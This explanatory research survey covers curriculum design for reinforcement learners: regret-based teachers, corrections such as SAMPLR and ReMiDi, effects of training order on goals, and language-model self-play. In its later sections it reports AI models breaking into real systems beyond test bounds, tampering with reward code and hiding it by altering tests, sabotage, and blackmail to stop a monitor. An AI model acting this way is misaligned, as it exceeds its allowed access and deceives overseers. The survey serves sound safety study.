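To test the effect, Jiang and colleagues built a task in which the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. One fruit is correct in each level, but the agent can't tell which. A correct apple earns a reward of 3, a correct banana earns 10 and the wrong fruit earns nothing. The apple is correct with probability 0.7, so always eating the apple averages 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and always eating the banana averages 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. The apple is the better choice only when the probability that it is correct exceeds 10/13, or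 about 0.77.

Just reaching the fruit is hard, because the agent has to learn to kick locked doors open and can die from kicking a wall by mistake. Starting with few rooms therefore helps, but a curriculum that also changes how often each fruit is correct can mislead the agent.

A teacher that selects levels by regret shows apple levels to a student that always eats the banana. The best policy for an apple level eats the apple, so the student's regret is 3 in apple levels and 0 in banana levels. Once apple levels are common enough, the student does better by switching to the apple. Its regret in banana levels is then 10, so the teacher switches back to banana levels.

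The experiment went roughly this way. Under robust replay, which trains only on stored high-regret levels, the share of apple levels swung widely, and the agents finished with the lowest returns. Domain randomization kept the share of apple levels correct, but its agents struggled with the rooms and levelled off at an average return of about 1. Neither group learned to eat the banana consistently in 200 million steps.

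In a third version, the teacher still chose the rooms by regret, but the program drew the correct fruit according to the true odds. These agents solved levels with more rooms, and when they reached and ate a fruit, they learned to choose the banana. Robust replay did less damage at apple probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, because the teacher had to shift the odds further to change which fruit was best.

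Stopping the swings would not by itself produce the best policy. An ideal minimax regret student eats the apple with probability 3/13, which makes its expected regret 30/13, or about 2.31, in both kinds of level. Under the true odds, this student averages about 2.79, compared with 3.0 for always eating the banana. Ignoring the odds protects the agent when nobody knows them, but it lowers the agent's average return when the designer knows them.

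### Racing on black ice

The correct fruit matters only at the last step, so training with unusual odds provides no useful practice. Jiang and colleagues added black ice to the car-racing simulation. The car can't accelerate or brake on icy track, and its camera images don't show the ice. In the true distribution, the share of ice varies from track to track and averages about 6%. Training with more ice than that can provide useful practice, because a driver who rarely skids gets little practice at recovering.

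The researchers compared domain randomization, robust replay, replay with ice sampled at its true probability, and their own correction, SAMPLR. Each agent trained for 5 million steps and then drove on Formula One tracks, which are longer and more complex than the training tracks. The table gives average returns over ten runs.

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomization | Robust replay | Replay with true odds | SAMPLR |
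|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

The gap between 581 and 543 is weak evidence that adaptive selection did harm, since each average has a standard error of more than 20 points. The gap between robust replay and replay with the true odds is more convincing because the two methods differ mainly in whether the teacher controls the ice. Taking that control away raised the average return on the true distribution from 543 to 618.

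Under robust replay, the drivers surprisingly met less ice than they did on random tracks, whereas the teacher in the thought experiment shows too much. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because drivers can earn more on ice-free tracks and regret grows with the returns available. Too little ice in training also fits the poor results on very icy tracks. A designer therefore can't assume that a regret-based teacher will err on the side of caution. The researchers measured returns rather than driving style, so it is unclear whether these drivers were overconfident.

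### Keeping the practice and correcting the odds

With SAMPLR, the teacher can still choose very icy tracks, and the student drives on them. But the training update uses what would probably have happened under the true odds. Each step of driving involves four operations:

1. A second simulator copies the car's exact position and motion.
2. It redraws the ice on the track ahead, using the true odds and the amount of ice the car has already met.
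3. It applies the student's action there and records the reward and the next state.
4. The training algorithm learns from this result instead of the one on the actual track.

Before the car has moved, the expected share of ice is 1/16, or about 6%. After N<sub>ice</sub> icy pieces of track and N<sub>dry</sub> dry ones, it is

(1 + N<sub>ice</sub>) / (16 + N<sub>ice</sub> + N<sub>dry</sub>).

After twenty dry pieces of track, the chance that the next piece is icy falls to about 3%. After five icy and fifteen dry pieces, it rises to about 17%. A student on a very icy track therefore learns what to do after meeting a lot of ice, without learning to expect ice from the start. SAMPLR's students met more ice per piece of track than the others. This extra practice probably explains why they scored 195 on tracks with 40% ice, while students trained using replay with the true odds scored 75. SAMPLR's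 students also did just as well on the true distribution, so the practice had not made them too cautious.

Jiang and colleagues proved that if this training settles to within ε of an equilibrium, the student's decisions are within ε of the best possible under the true odds. This holds in the situations that arise in every level, including rare ones, not just on average.

SAMPLR requires the true odds and a simulator that can return to any state. A designer knows the odds in a game of chance and can sometimes estimate them from data in other settings. The racing experiment used exact odds and a perfect second simulator, so its results apply to ideal conditions. The odds will be hardest to obtain for rare combinations of features that nobody has thought to measure, which is also where proxy goals are likely to go unnoticed.

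### Regret that training cannot remove

A hidden fact can also stop the teacher from showing other levels at all. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching it earns 1 and failing earns −1. A student that guesses averages 0 in each maze, while the best policy for that maze earns 1, so the student's regret is 1 in both. No policy can lower this regret in both mazes at once, so it is called irreducible regret.

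Suppose the teacher can also choose ordinary mazes, where the student earns at most 0.9 for success and 0 for failure. The student's regret there cannot exceed 0.9, so a teacher that maximizes regret ends up showing only the two T-mazes, each half the time. The student has nothing left to learn in them, and it may never see the ordinary mazes where it could still improve. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

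Rewarding agents for exploring can cause a similar problem, known as the noisy television. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains that an agent rewarded for seeing things it can't predict may get stuck on random noise, because its reward does not distinguish what it has yet to learn from what nobody could predict.

Selecting tasks by learnability would not reliably avoid stagnation, because the T-mazes would keep the highest possible score, as the hidden coin flip did. Rutherford and colleagues limit the score to tasks that involve no randomness and end in either success or failure.

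In the fruit task, though, learnability might do better than regret. A student that eats the banana 90% of the time succeeds in 90% of banana levels and 10% of apple levels. Both kinds of level have a learnability of 0.09, so learnability gives no reason to make either kind more common. No one appears to have tested learnability on hidden facts of this kind.

Beukman and colleagues tested regret-based selection in several tasks, using exact regret so that estimation errors could not explain the results. In one task, the agent picks one of 64 levers and earns 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. In some levels the agent can see which lever is correct, and in the others it can't and the rewards are ten times as large. When the answer is hidden, guessing earns about −9.7 on average, while the best policy for that level earns 10, so the irreducible regret is about 19.7. When the answer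 is visible, even an agent that always picks a wrong lever has a regret of only 2.

The teacher therefore set almost only tasks in which the answer was hidden. Its students failed when the answer was visible, even though they only had to read it. They still met the minimax regret standard, because their worst-case regret could not have been lower.

In another test, the teacher could blindfold agents in a maze, and it did so almost every time. The agents still solved many ordinary mazes, so agents don't always lose a skill that the teacher neglects.

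### Setting levels aside

Beukman and colleagues refine minimax regret by solving the problem in stages:

1. The teacher and student train in the usual way until neither can improve.
2. The algorithm fixes the student's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels the teacher chose, and removes those levels.
3. Training resumes on the remaining levels, and the student may change only what it does in other situations.

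The second and third stages repeat until no levels remain. Beukman and colleagues proved that this never raises the worst-case regret, and that the largest regret among the remaining levels never rises from one round to the next. In their example, the algorithm removes the T-mazes first. The teacher then turns to ordinary mazes, which the student can tell apart from the T-mazes.

The practical version of the method, ReMiDi, runs a small number of rounds and keeps a separate store of levels for each. Its students did no better than chance when the levers were hidden, as must be true of any method, but performed perfectly when the levers were visible. In another experiment, with simulated robots, the teacher could set either walking tasks or tasks in which the robot guessed a hidden action for a large reward or penalty. Robust replay concentrated on the guessing tasks. A four-legged robot trained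 with robust replay scored −50 when tested on walking, while one trained with ReMiDi scored 257.

ReMiDi requires information about which situations can arise in which levels. The researchers could calculate this exactly, but a designer of a larger task might not be able to.

They also built these tasks to have high irreducible regret, and concede that such regret has caused little trouble in many earlier benchmarks. In some of those benchmarks, one policy can do well in every level. They add that inaccurate regret estimates make the problem less severe. This complicates the case for better estimates. Exact estimates gave the best protection against a proxy goal in the mice's fully visible mazes, but when facts are hidden from the learner, exact estimates can keep the teacher choosing levels from which the learner can learn nothing more.

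ReMiDi and SAMPLR can't replace each other. In the fruit task, ReMiDi would lock in the choice that minimizes worst-case regret, whatever the true odds. SAMPLR would correct the odds, but Beukman and colleagues point out that it assumes the teacher keeps showing every possibility that occurs in deployment. Regret stagnation violates that assumption.

### A weaker guarantee against proxy goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved a weaker version of their guarantee, for agents with a limited view. It allows a shortfall in deployment of up to ε + g instead of ε, where

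g = (lowest achievable worst-case regret) − (lowest achievable average regret in deployment).

The term g is called the irreducible regret gap. The shortfall is relative to the best policy with the same limited view. If the learner has a full view, both terms are zero and the original guarantee holds.

In the fruit task, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is about 2.31. Always eating the banana gives the lowest average regret under the true odds, since it loses 3 in 70% of levels, or 2.1 on average. So g is about 0.21, exactly what the ideal minimax regret student loses.

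The gap can be much larger. If the teacher can choose T-mazes but deployment contains only ordinary mazes, the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so g is 1. The reward in an ordinary maze is at most 0.9, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A student that goes to the lamp in every ordinary maze and guesses in the T-mazes has a worst-case regret of 1, the same as a student that always goes to the exit, so minimax regret alone no longer rules out the proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues, but the mice in their experiments saw everything, so those results don't show how well the refinement would work here.

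### Wrong odds or a wrong goal?

An agent that misjudges the odds can behave just like an agent with the wrong goal. A student that always eats the apple acts as if it thought the apple was correct more than 10/13 of the time, or as if it knew the true odds but valued a correct apple at more than about 4.3 instead of 3. Similarly, a car that crawls in fair weather may be overestimating the chance of ice, or it may have slowness as a goal.

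Revealing the hidden fact can help distinguish an agent that misjudged the odds from one that has the wrong goal. If a label marks the banana as correct, an agent that misjudged the odds should eat the banana, while an agent whose goal is apples should still eat the apple. This test works only if the agent already knows how to use the label. The students who failed with visible levers had hardly ever trained with a visible answer, so their failure isn't evidence of which lever they preferred.

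A mistaken belief may also explain only part of an agent's behaviour outside training. Moyo (2026) reports in *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* that Claude models broke into three organisations' live systems during security tests that their instructions described as sealed off. According to Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET*, one model continued its attack after suspecting that the target was real.

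A learner can have the right goal but the wrong odds. The overcautious driver may be following the best policy for the true reward, given how often ice appeared in training. An agent with a proxy goal, by contrast, can fail even when it can see everything it needs. If the whole level is visible, adding levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal helps correct a proxy goal, even if their share of training doesn't match their real frequency. But when the relevant fact is hidden, that share affects which policy is best, so adding rare levels can teach the learner the wrong odds.

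Both problems can arise in a single maze. Suppose the agent can see the lamp from anywhere but the exit only from close by, and the lamp hangs over the exit in 98% of real mazes. Going to the lamp first is then a sensible way to look for the exit. The agent's goal becomes apparent only when it finds a dead end at the lamp and then either searches elsewhere or stays there. A teacher that put the lamp away from the exit in most training mazes would discourage staying, but it could also teach the agent to ignore a useful clue.

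A correction like SAMPLR's could in principle avoid that trade-off. At the start of the maze, the updates would use the true 98%, so the agent would still go to the lamp first. Reaching the dead end would show that the lamp was misplaced, and extra practice from that point on would not distort the odds.

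## How earlier tasks shape later goals

A curriculum determines when an agent trains on each task as well as how often. The earlier proof that the choice of start states does not change the best policy does not account for timing. Suppose two agents finish training in the same mazes and both master them, but one began training in different mazes. They earn the same return at the end of training, yet they may go to different places in a maze that neither has seen.

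The order in which an agent meets challenges can affect how well it learns to handle them. In *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros*, Ponnock and Ho (2026) rebuilt the game's opening level, cut it into six segments and rearranged them. In the original order, which begins with open ground and a single enemy, agents finished the level in 94.7% of their last 500 episodes. With the segments reversed, the average was 48.5%, and four of the ten agents almost never finished. The experiment changed the order within a level rather than across training, but an agent that keeps dying at a hard opening gets no practice at what follows. The experiment can't show whether order affects goals, because the agents could only stand still, jump or move right.

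### Two goals in a row

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young tested agents' goals directly. Each agent saw a picture of a small maze containing one object, such as a red cross. Reaching the object earned a reward of 1, and every other step carried a penalty of 0.1. The objects came in three colours and four shapes, making 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps, then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red or black objects. This second stage produced 96 more agents.

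If a maze contains only a red cross, an agent earns the same reward whether it heads for red things, crosses or any object, so the maze can't show which goal the agent is pursuing. The test mazes therefore contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, if either, in 100 episodes. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on.

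These agents had never earned a reward for choosing between two objects, so they might have chosen erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the agent picks A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(score of A − score of B)</sup>).

The scores, fitted to three-quarters of the pairs, predicted which object an agent would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Such scores could not fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, so the agents' preferences were mostly coherent. Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour did, and the cross had the strongest influence of all.

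Agents often kept preferences from the first training stage after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to value crosses, but it still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds. To test whether this held generally, the researchers compared training sequences that differed in only one feature of the first goal. Agents valued a feature much more if it had been part of their first goal, even when the second goal lacked it.

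When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, but the value it placed on the new feature grew much less. For example, an agent trained on another red shape and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. In the training curves, an agent's reward usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered. In some sequences it never dropped, because the agent already went to objects with the shared feature. Such an agent has little left to learn, which may explain why it valued the new feature less.

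In these cases, when two goals shared a feature, agents often valued the cross much less if it came in the second goal than in the first. When the goals had nothing in common, reversing their order made no strong difference.

### Why a shared feature blocks a new one

Brown and Young explain these results with a simple model. Every feature has a value, and an object's score is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal adjusts the values of that goal's features until its score reaches a target. If all features are equally easy to learn, each of the goal's n features changes by

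(target − goal's current score) / n,

and the other features keep their values. Geometrically, the sets of values that give a red cross exactly the target score form a flat surface, called a hyperplane. Training moves the agent's values to the nearest point on that surface, and the next stage moves them from there to the nearest point on the next goal's surface.

Suppose the target is 1 and every value starts at 0. The table shows an agent that trains on a red cross and then on a red ring.

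| | Red | Cross | Ring | Score of red cross | Score of red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After the red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

When the second stage begins, the red ring already scores 0.5 because it is red. Training adds the missing 0.5, split equally between red and ring. The cross shape keeps its value because no ring maze contains a cross, so the red cross, the old goal, ends with a higher score than the red ring, the current one. In a maze with both objects, this agent would choose the red cross in about 56% of the episodes in which it reached either. An agent trained only on the red ring would score the ring at 1 and the red cross at 0.5, and would usually choose the ring.

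Reversing the training order makes the agent prefer the ring to the cross. If the goals share no features, as with a blue diamond and a red ring, every feature ends at 0.5 and both objects score 1 in either order. Mixing red crosses and red rings evenly from the start would also keep the earlier goal from gaining an advantage. Red would settle at 2/3 and each shape at 1/3, so both objects would score 1.

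This closely resembles a model of animal learning by the psychologist Robert Rescorla. In what psychologists call blocking, an animal that has learned to expect food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone, because the tone already predicts the food.

The old goal loses value if it appears in the new mazes but gives no reward. Brown and Young also trained agents with such an object, called a distractor. If the agent trains on the red ring with the red cross as a distractor, then by their formula the first update raises the value of ring, lowers the value of cross by about three-quarters as much, and changes the value of red only slightly. A maze with both objects is a distinguishing level, because an agent still pursuing the cross does badly there.

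### How much depends on the order

In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. The model has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents in the enlarged experiment. The table shows the average prediction error, meaning how far the predicted choices diverge from the observed ones, for this model and some alternatives.

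| Model | Error, fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Uses every stage but ignores their order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Treats all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

An agent's earlier goals clearly mattered, since ignoring them raised the error from 0.151 to 0.204. Ignoring only their order raised it to 0.153. Order made more difference in the harder test in the last column, but the effect was still modest. One reason may be that few sequences could show an effect of order, since only 40 of the 96 ordinary two-stage sequences have goals that share exactly one feature. Brown and Young also suggest that their model may not fully capture how order works.

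Each agent was trained only once, so chance could explain some individual results, although the many similar sequences partly make up for this. All the agents used the same kind of network and training algorithm. The schedules were also fixed in advance, with the same number of steps in every stage, so extending the results to a teacher that reacts to the student's performance is an inference.

### Language models trained in stages

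Developers train language models in stages too. A model first learns to predict text (pretraining), then usually imitates example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then learns from preferences or rewards. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that the order of these stages can matter because reinforcement learning uses answers that the current model writes, so earlier stages change the data it learns from.

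Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested whether later training can remove an opinion. They used survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They first trained eleven copies of a model to imitate answers, varying the share of Democratic answers from 0% to 100% across the copies, and then trained the copies on a new mixture.

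When the new stage also used imitation, the model's earlier training hardly mattered, and a roughly balanced mixture brought all 11 copies to an even split. With DPO, a method that trains a model to prefer one given answer to another, a balanced mixture left the copies close to their original opinions. With GRPO, no mixture could restore an even split in some copies, probably because a copy that always gives the Republican answer never produces the other answer for training to reward.

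Two models can give similar answers today and respond very differently to the next round of training, depending on their earlier training. Liu and colleagues took models with three stages of training and trained them further on answers from the party they now opposed. This flipped 25% to 28% of answers in models that had kept the same leaning since the first stage, and 62% to 83% in models whose original leaning had reversed in later stages.

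In other experiments, late training had more influence than early training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, gave copies of a small model two batches of text at the end of pretraining, in different orders. One batch was ordinary web text, and the other contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. Every copy was then trained to refuse harmful requests, and after that trained with DPO on general helpfulness, which made refusals less common. Averaged over three tests, the refusal rate fell by about 21 percentage points when the safety text had come last and about 36 points when it had come first.

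Lu and colleagues trained one copy of a model on safety text and another on web text, then taught both to refuse harmful requests. The two copies' refusal scores were within about a point of each other. Both then learned equally well to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, but the refusal score fell by 6.1 points for the copy trained on safety text and by 16.9 for the other. Tests before this last stage would not have revealed the difference. The protection nearly vanished when safety text made up only about 0.01% of the earlier training. Copies trained on safety text also refused more harmless requests, so they had kept a general habit of refusing rather than better judgement about harm.

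These results are consistent with the maze experiments. Ring mazes contained no crosses, so an agent lost nothing by continuing to value crosses. But later training on different text can overwrite what a model learned from the safety text.

Correction can also be incomplete in ways that ordinary tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write code with undisclosed security flaws, which also made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then trained it on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. It almost stopped giving harmful answers to standard questions, but still gave them 0.41% of the time when the prompt asked for an answer formatted like code, compared with none from the original model. When they instead trained GPT-4o on a mix of the two kinds of data, with 20% flawed code, it gave harmful answers to the code-like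 prompt 22.3% of the time. The amounts of data differed, so the comparison is rough, but ending with good examples seems to have worked much better than mixing them in.

### A sequence of gameable tasks

In the best-known experiment on task sequences in language models, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, 2024) trained a model on a series of tasks with faulty rewards, where it could cheat in increasingly serious ways. Early tasks rewarded it for agreeing with a user's political views, and later ones for altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The final test, which was not part of training, gave the model access to the code that calculated its reward.

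After training on gameable tasks, the model rewrote code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730. In seven of these cases, it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 attempts. Training the model to stop cheating on the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. The comparison with the helpful model is good evidence that the gameable tasks caused the tampering, but it doesn't show that their order mattered. Testing that would require training a model on the same tasks in a shuffled order.

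MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) later studied ordinary programming tasks with exploitable tests instead of a staged sequence. They used real training environments from the AI company Anthropic, according to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. Models that learned to exploit the tests also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users, although the tests had never rewarded either behavior.

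Attempts to repeat this have given mixed results. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried it with openly available models and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models reliably learned to cheat, but wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and some runs.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, did find the wider effect. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, with a prompt that hinted at ways to cheat. They then scored its behaviour on ten measures, including whether it would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law. The scores rose as models learned to cheat, but not in control models trained on a version of the tasks patched to prevent cheating. Reinforcement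 learning on programming problems was therefore not enough on its own to cause the change.

The researchers also tested whether earlier training could prevent this wider effect. Before the programming tasks, some copies read about 56,000 artificial documents that presented exploiting tests as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. These copies then described such cheating favourably, even when challenged. After learning to cheat, however, they misbehaved more than copies that had not read the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 for misbehaviour compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Putting a similar message in the prompt during the programming tasks prevented the wider effect in ordinary copies.

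A different set of documents worked as intended. These documents described models that exploit tests as tending to prefer judging actions by their consequences. Neither reading the documents alone nor learning to cheat alone substantially changed the model's answers to ethical questions, but a model that did both gave answers based on consequences much more often. Early training can thus determine what later training teaches, even if it has no obvious effect at first.

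Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association but can't easily override an old one, such as a link learned in pretraining between cheating and bad behaviour. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and the failed attempt used far less text than pretraining does.

In all these programming experiments, the reward was faulty, so the cheating was a case of reward misspecification. The wider misbehaviour is harder to classify, because the faulty reward did not directly reinforce it. These studies strengthen the case for keeping exploitable tasks out of every stage of training, but they do not show whether training on such tasks early does more damage than training on them late.

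### What an easy start can teach

Easy-first and reverse curricula usually begin with their least varied tasks. An agent that always starts one step from the exit sees the same few surroundings, and it can come to value anything that is always beside the exit as well as the exit itself. A reverse curriculum also keeps the same exit throughout. In the maze experiments, the order of tasks mattered only when successive goals had something in common, so early lessons are most likely to affect later ones in this kind of sequence.

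Suppose every early maze has a lamp over the exit, and later mazes have no lamp. The additive model predicts that early training gives the exit and the lamp a value of 0.5 each. In the later mazes, the exit's value must reach the target by itself, so it rises to 1. The lamp's value stays at 0.5, so the agent may still be drawn to a lamp it meets elsewhere.

If the agent trains in the reverse order, the exit reaches a value of 1 before the agent ever sees a lamp. When lamps then appear over the exits, the score is already at its target, so the lamp gains no value. Blocking can therefore protect either the intended goal or a proxy, depending on which the agent learns to value first.

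This suggests varying the things around the goal from the beginning, while the task is still easy. A designer can start the agent one step from the exit and still move the lamp, remove it or put it over a nearby dead end. This adds little difficulty because the agent can still find the exit by exploring at random. If the designer waits until the agent must cross the whole maze, the problem could be harder to correct, because the agent may already have learned to seek the lamp.

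An adaptive teacher could make either outcome more likely. If it adds harder mazes only after the student reliably solves the easy ones, an early proxy would have time to become established, because the teacher would treat a student that succeeds by following the lamp as having mastered the easy mazes. Mixing in ordinary mazes from the start would give the proxy less time, provided that the lamp and the exit are in different places in some of them.

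## Language models that set their own tasks

DiCode used a language model to write levels for a separate agent, but a language model can also write tasks for itself. In proposer-solver self-play, a proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them. The solver earns reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns reward for tasks that are hard but not impossible for the solver. Often a single model plays both roles, with a different prompt for each.

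The idea began with agents that move around and handle objects. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) traces it to asymmetric self-play, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues proposed in 2017 and OpenAI applied to robotic manipulation in 2021. In that version, the proposer earned a reward when the solver failed. On its own, this reward favours impossible tasks. PAIRED rules them out with its antagonist, while many language model methods require the solver itself to succeed at least once.

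Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, applied the loop to programming without any human-written tasks. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The solver then has to work out the part it can't see, which may be the output, the input or the program. If the solver gets a share s of its attempts right, the proposer earns

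1 − s when 0 < s < 1, and nothing when s is 0 or 1.

Suppose each of k attempts succeeds independently with probability p. The proposer's average reward is then (1 − p) − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. With eight attempts, this peaks when p is about 0.26, so the proposer is rewarded most for tasks harder than those the learnability score favours, which are solved half the time. With 16 attempts, the peak moves to about 0.17.

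*CompassPlay* (2026) reran Absolute Zero with a 7-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy rose from 46.6% to 56.9% on coding tests and from 40.5% to 47.7% on mathematics, although the model practised only coding tasks. A single run that trained only the solver role reached 55.0% and 48.0%, so most of the benefit came from practice at solving. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty added about two points on coding and nothing on mathematics.

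### Tasks that earn reward but teach little

A proposer can earn this reward with a task that has no definite answer. For example, it might write a Python program that prints a set of words in an order that changes on each run. The solver matches the recorded output only by luck, so s lies between 0 and 1 and the proposer is rewarded. The solver has nothing to learn, as with the hidden coin flip. If the proposer also supplies the reference answer, it can make an easy task look hard by giving a wrong one.

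In *Skill Self-Play*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give the proposer a reward of 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, where s is the solver's success rate. The reward peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. They warn that this reward alone encourages ill-posed and unsolvable tasks, so the proposer gets no reward for a task that fails a validity check. For tasks that require calling a software tool with the right arguments, the check covers the task's format and some rules specific to tool-calling tasks. It also requires the most common of ten solver answers to match the proposer's. A library of task patterns guides the proposer, and the system revises the library after each round.

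They compared this method with unguided self-play, which only filters tasks after the proposer has written them. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 60.2% on tool-use tests before training, 64.1% after unguided self-play and 66.7% with the full method. Unguided self-play left one 8-billion-parameter model almost where it started, at 20.8%, because that model could not write valid tasks unaided. The full method raised its score to 63.6%. On logic puzzles, unguided self-play produced too few valid tasks to train on. Unguided self-play did raise a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 22.2% to 59.0%, though the full method raised it further, to 64.5%.

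A valid task can still be useless. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every proof. They started with 3,323 theorems. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a related one that was meant to be easier. The proposer's reward was 1 − s if the solver sometimes proved the new theorem and the theorem was not among the easiest 30% in its batch. A third copy of the model, the guide, scored each new theorem for relevance and clarity, and the researchers multiplied the proposer's reward by that score.

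Without the guide, the proposer drifted toward long theorems whose conclusions were chains of clauses joined by "or". Such conclusions made up less than 10% of the original theorems but eventually more than 80% of the proposer's, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times its original length. Lean did not prevent this because it only guarantees that a proof is correct, not that the theorem is worth proving. The solver could prove far more of the proposer's theorems, so it had more to train on, but it made slower progress on the original ones.

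Removing the guide did modest damage. From fitted curves, Bailey and colleagues projected that the version with the guide would eventually prove 67.1% of the original theorems and the version without it 65.5%. They treat differences below 1.1 points with caution, and this one is 1.6 points. Both versions did much better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems. Training with a proposer that had no guide and saw none of the unproved theorems did no better than ordinary training, although the proposer wrote many difficult problems.

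The guide also depended on human judgement, because the researchers read the generated theorems during a long trial run, noted their faults, and revised its instructions to mark down theorems with those faults. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a formula to score the structure of optimization problems, such as planning deliveries at the lowest cost. The proposer gets no reward for a problem without an optimal solution, and a smaller reward for one padded with duplicated parts. This worked better than a reward based on how often the solver succeeded.

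The solver can also stop the proposer from learning. Bailey and colleagues found that, with one common training algorithm, the solver soon gave nearly the same answer every time it saw a given problem. Its success rates then clustered at 0 and 1, and the proposer stopped learning because it gets no reward at those rates.

### Seven versions of one loop

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested whether the rewards or the choice of admitted tasks keeps self-play stable. One 4-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs and predicted what they would print. The researchers varied three things:

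- **The filter.** When it was on, a program entered the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. When it was off, any response that the system could read as a task went in.
- **The solver's reward.** The solver earned reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with itself. In the second case, each of 16 answers earned the share of the 16 that were the same.
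- **The proposer's reward.** The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the true output or the output that the proposer had claimed.

The researchers repeated the experiments on a twin task that uses a small artificial language. The language has 15 operations on whole numbers, so an expression never has two possible answers. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 0.14 on coding and 0.53 on the twin task.

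| Filter | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Coding accuracy | Twin-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Self-agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
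| Off | Claimed output | Self-agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On coding tasks, the solver learned in every run that used the filter, even when it was never shown a true answer. Without the filter, every run collapsed, even when both rewards used the true output. The unfiltered pools filled with programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimals were displayed, or side effects. Comparing an answer with one recorded output of such a program gives the solver little useful feedback.

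On the twin task, which can't produce ambiguous outputs, the unfiltered solvers trained on true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy, and only the solvers rewarded for self-agreement collapsed. If 12 of 16 answers are "7", each of those earns 0.75, while a lone different answer earns about 0.06 even if it is correct. Training therefore makes "7" more common. Once all 16 answers agree, each earns 1 and training on that task has no further effect. Within about 200 steps of the unfiltered coding runs, these solvers were earning almost full reward while giving almost no correct answers.

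With the filter on, the same reward raised coding accuracy from 0.14 to 0.67, probably because correct answers to a clear question all match, while wrong ones tend to differ. Chen and colleagues got results that fit this explanation. They rewarded a solver for matching the majority of its own answers to the proposer's math problems, which nearly always have one right answer. Accuracy on three-digit multiplication rose from 79% to 95%. On algebra it rose from 44% to 60%, but rewarding only correct formatting was enough to raise it to 55%.

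### Why a truthful proposer made things worse

Among the unfiltered coding runs with self-agreement, the solver collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the grounded proposer paradox. They suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner, better-structured programs, on which the solver's answers agree more easily, so the solver reaches complete agreement in fewer steps. The proposer's access to true outputs doesn't help the solver, because the solver's own reward never uses them.

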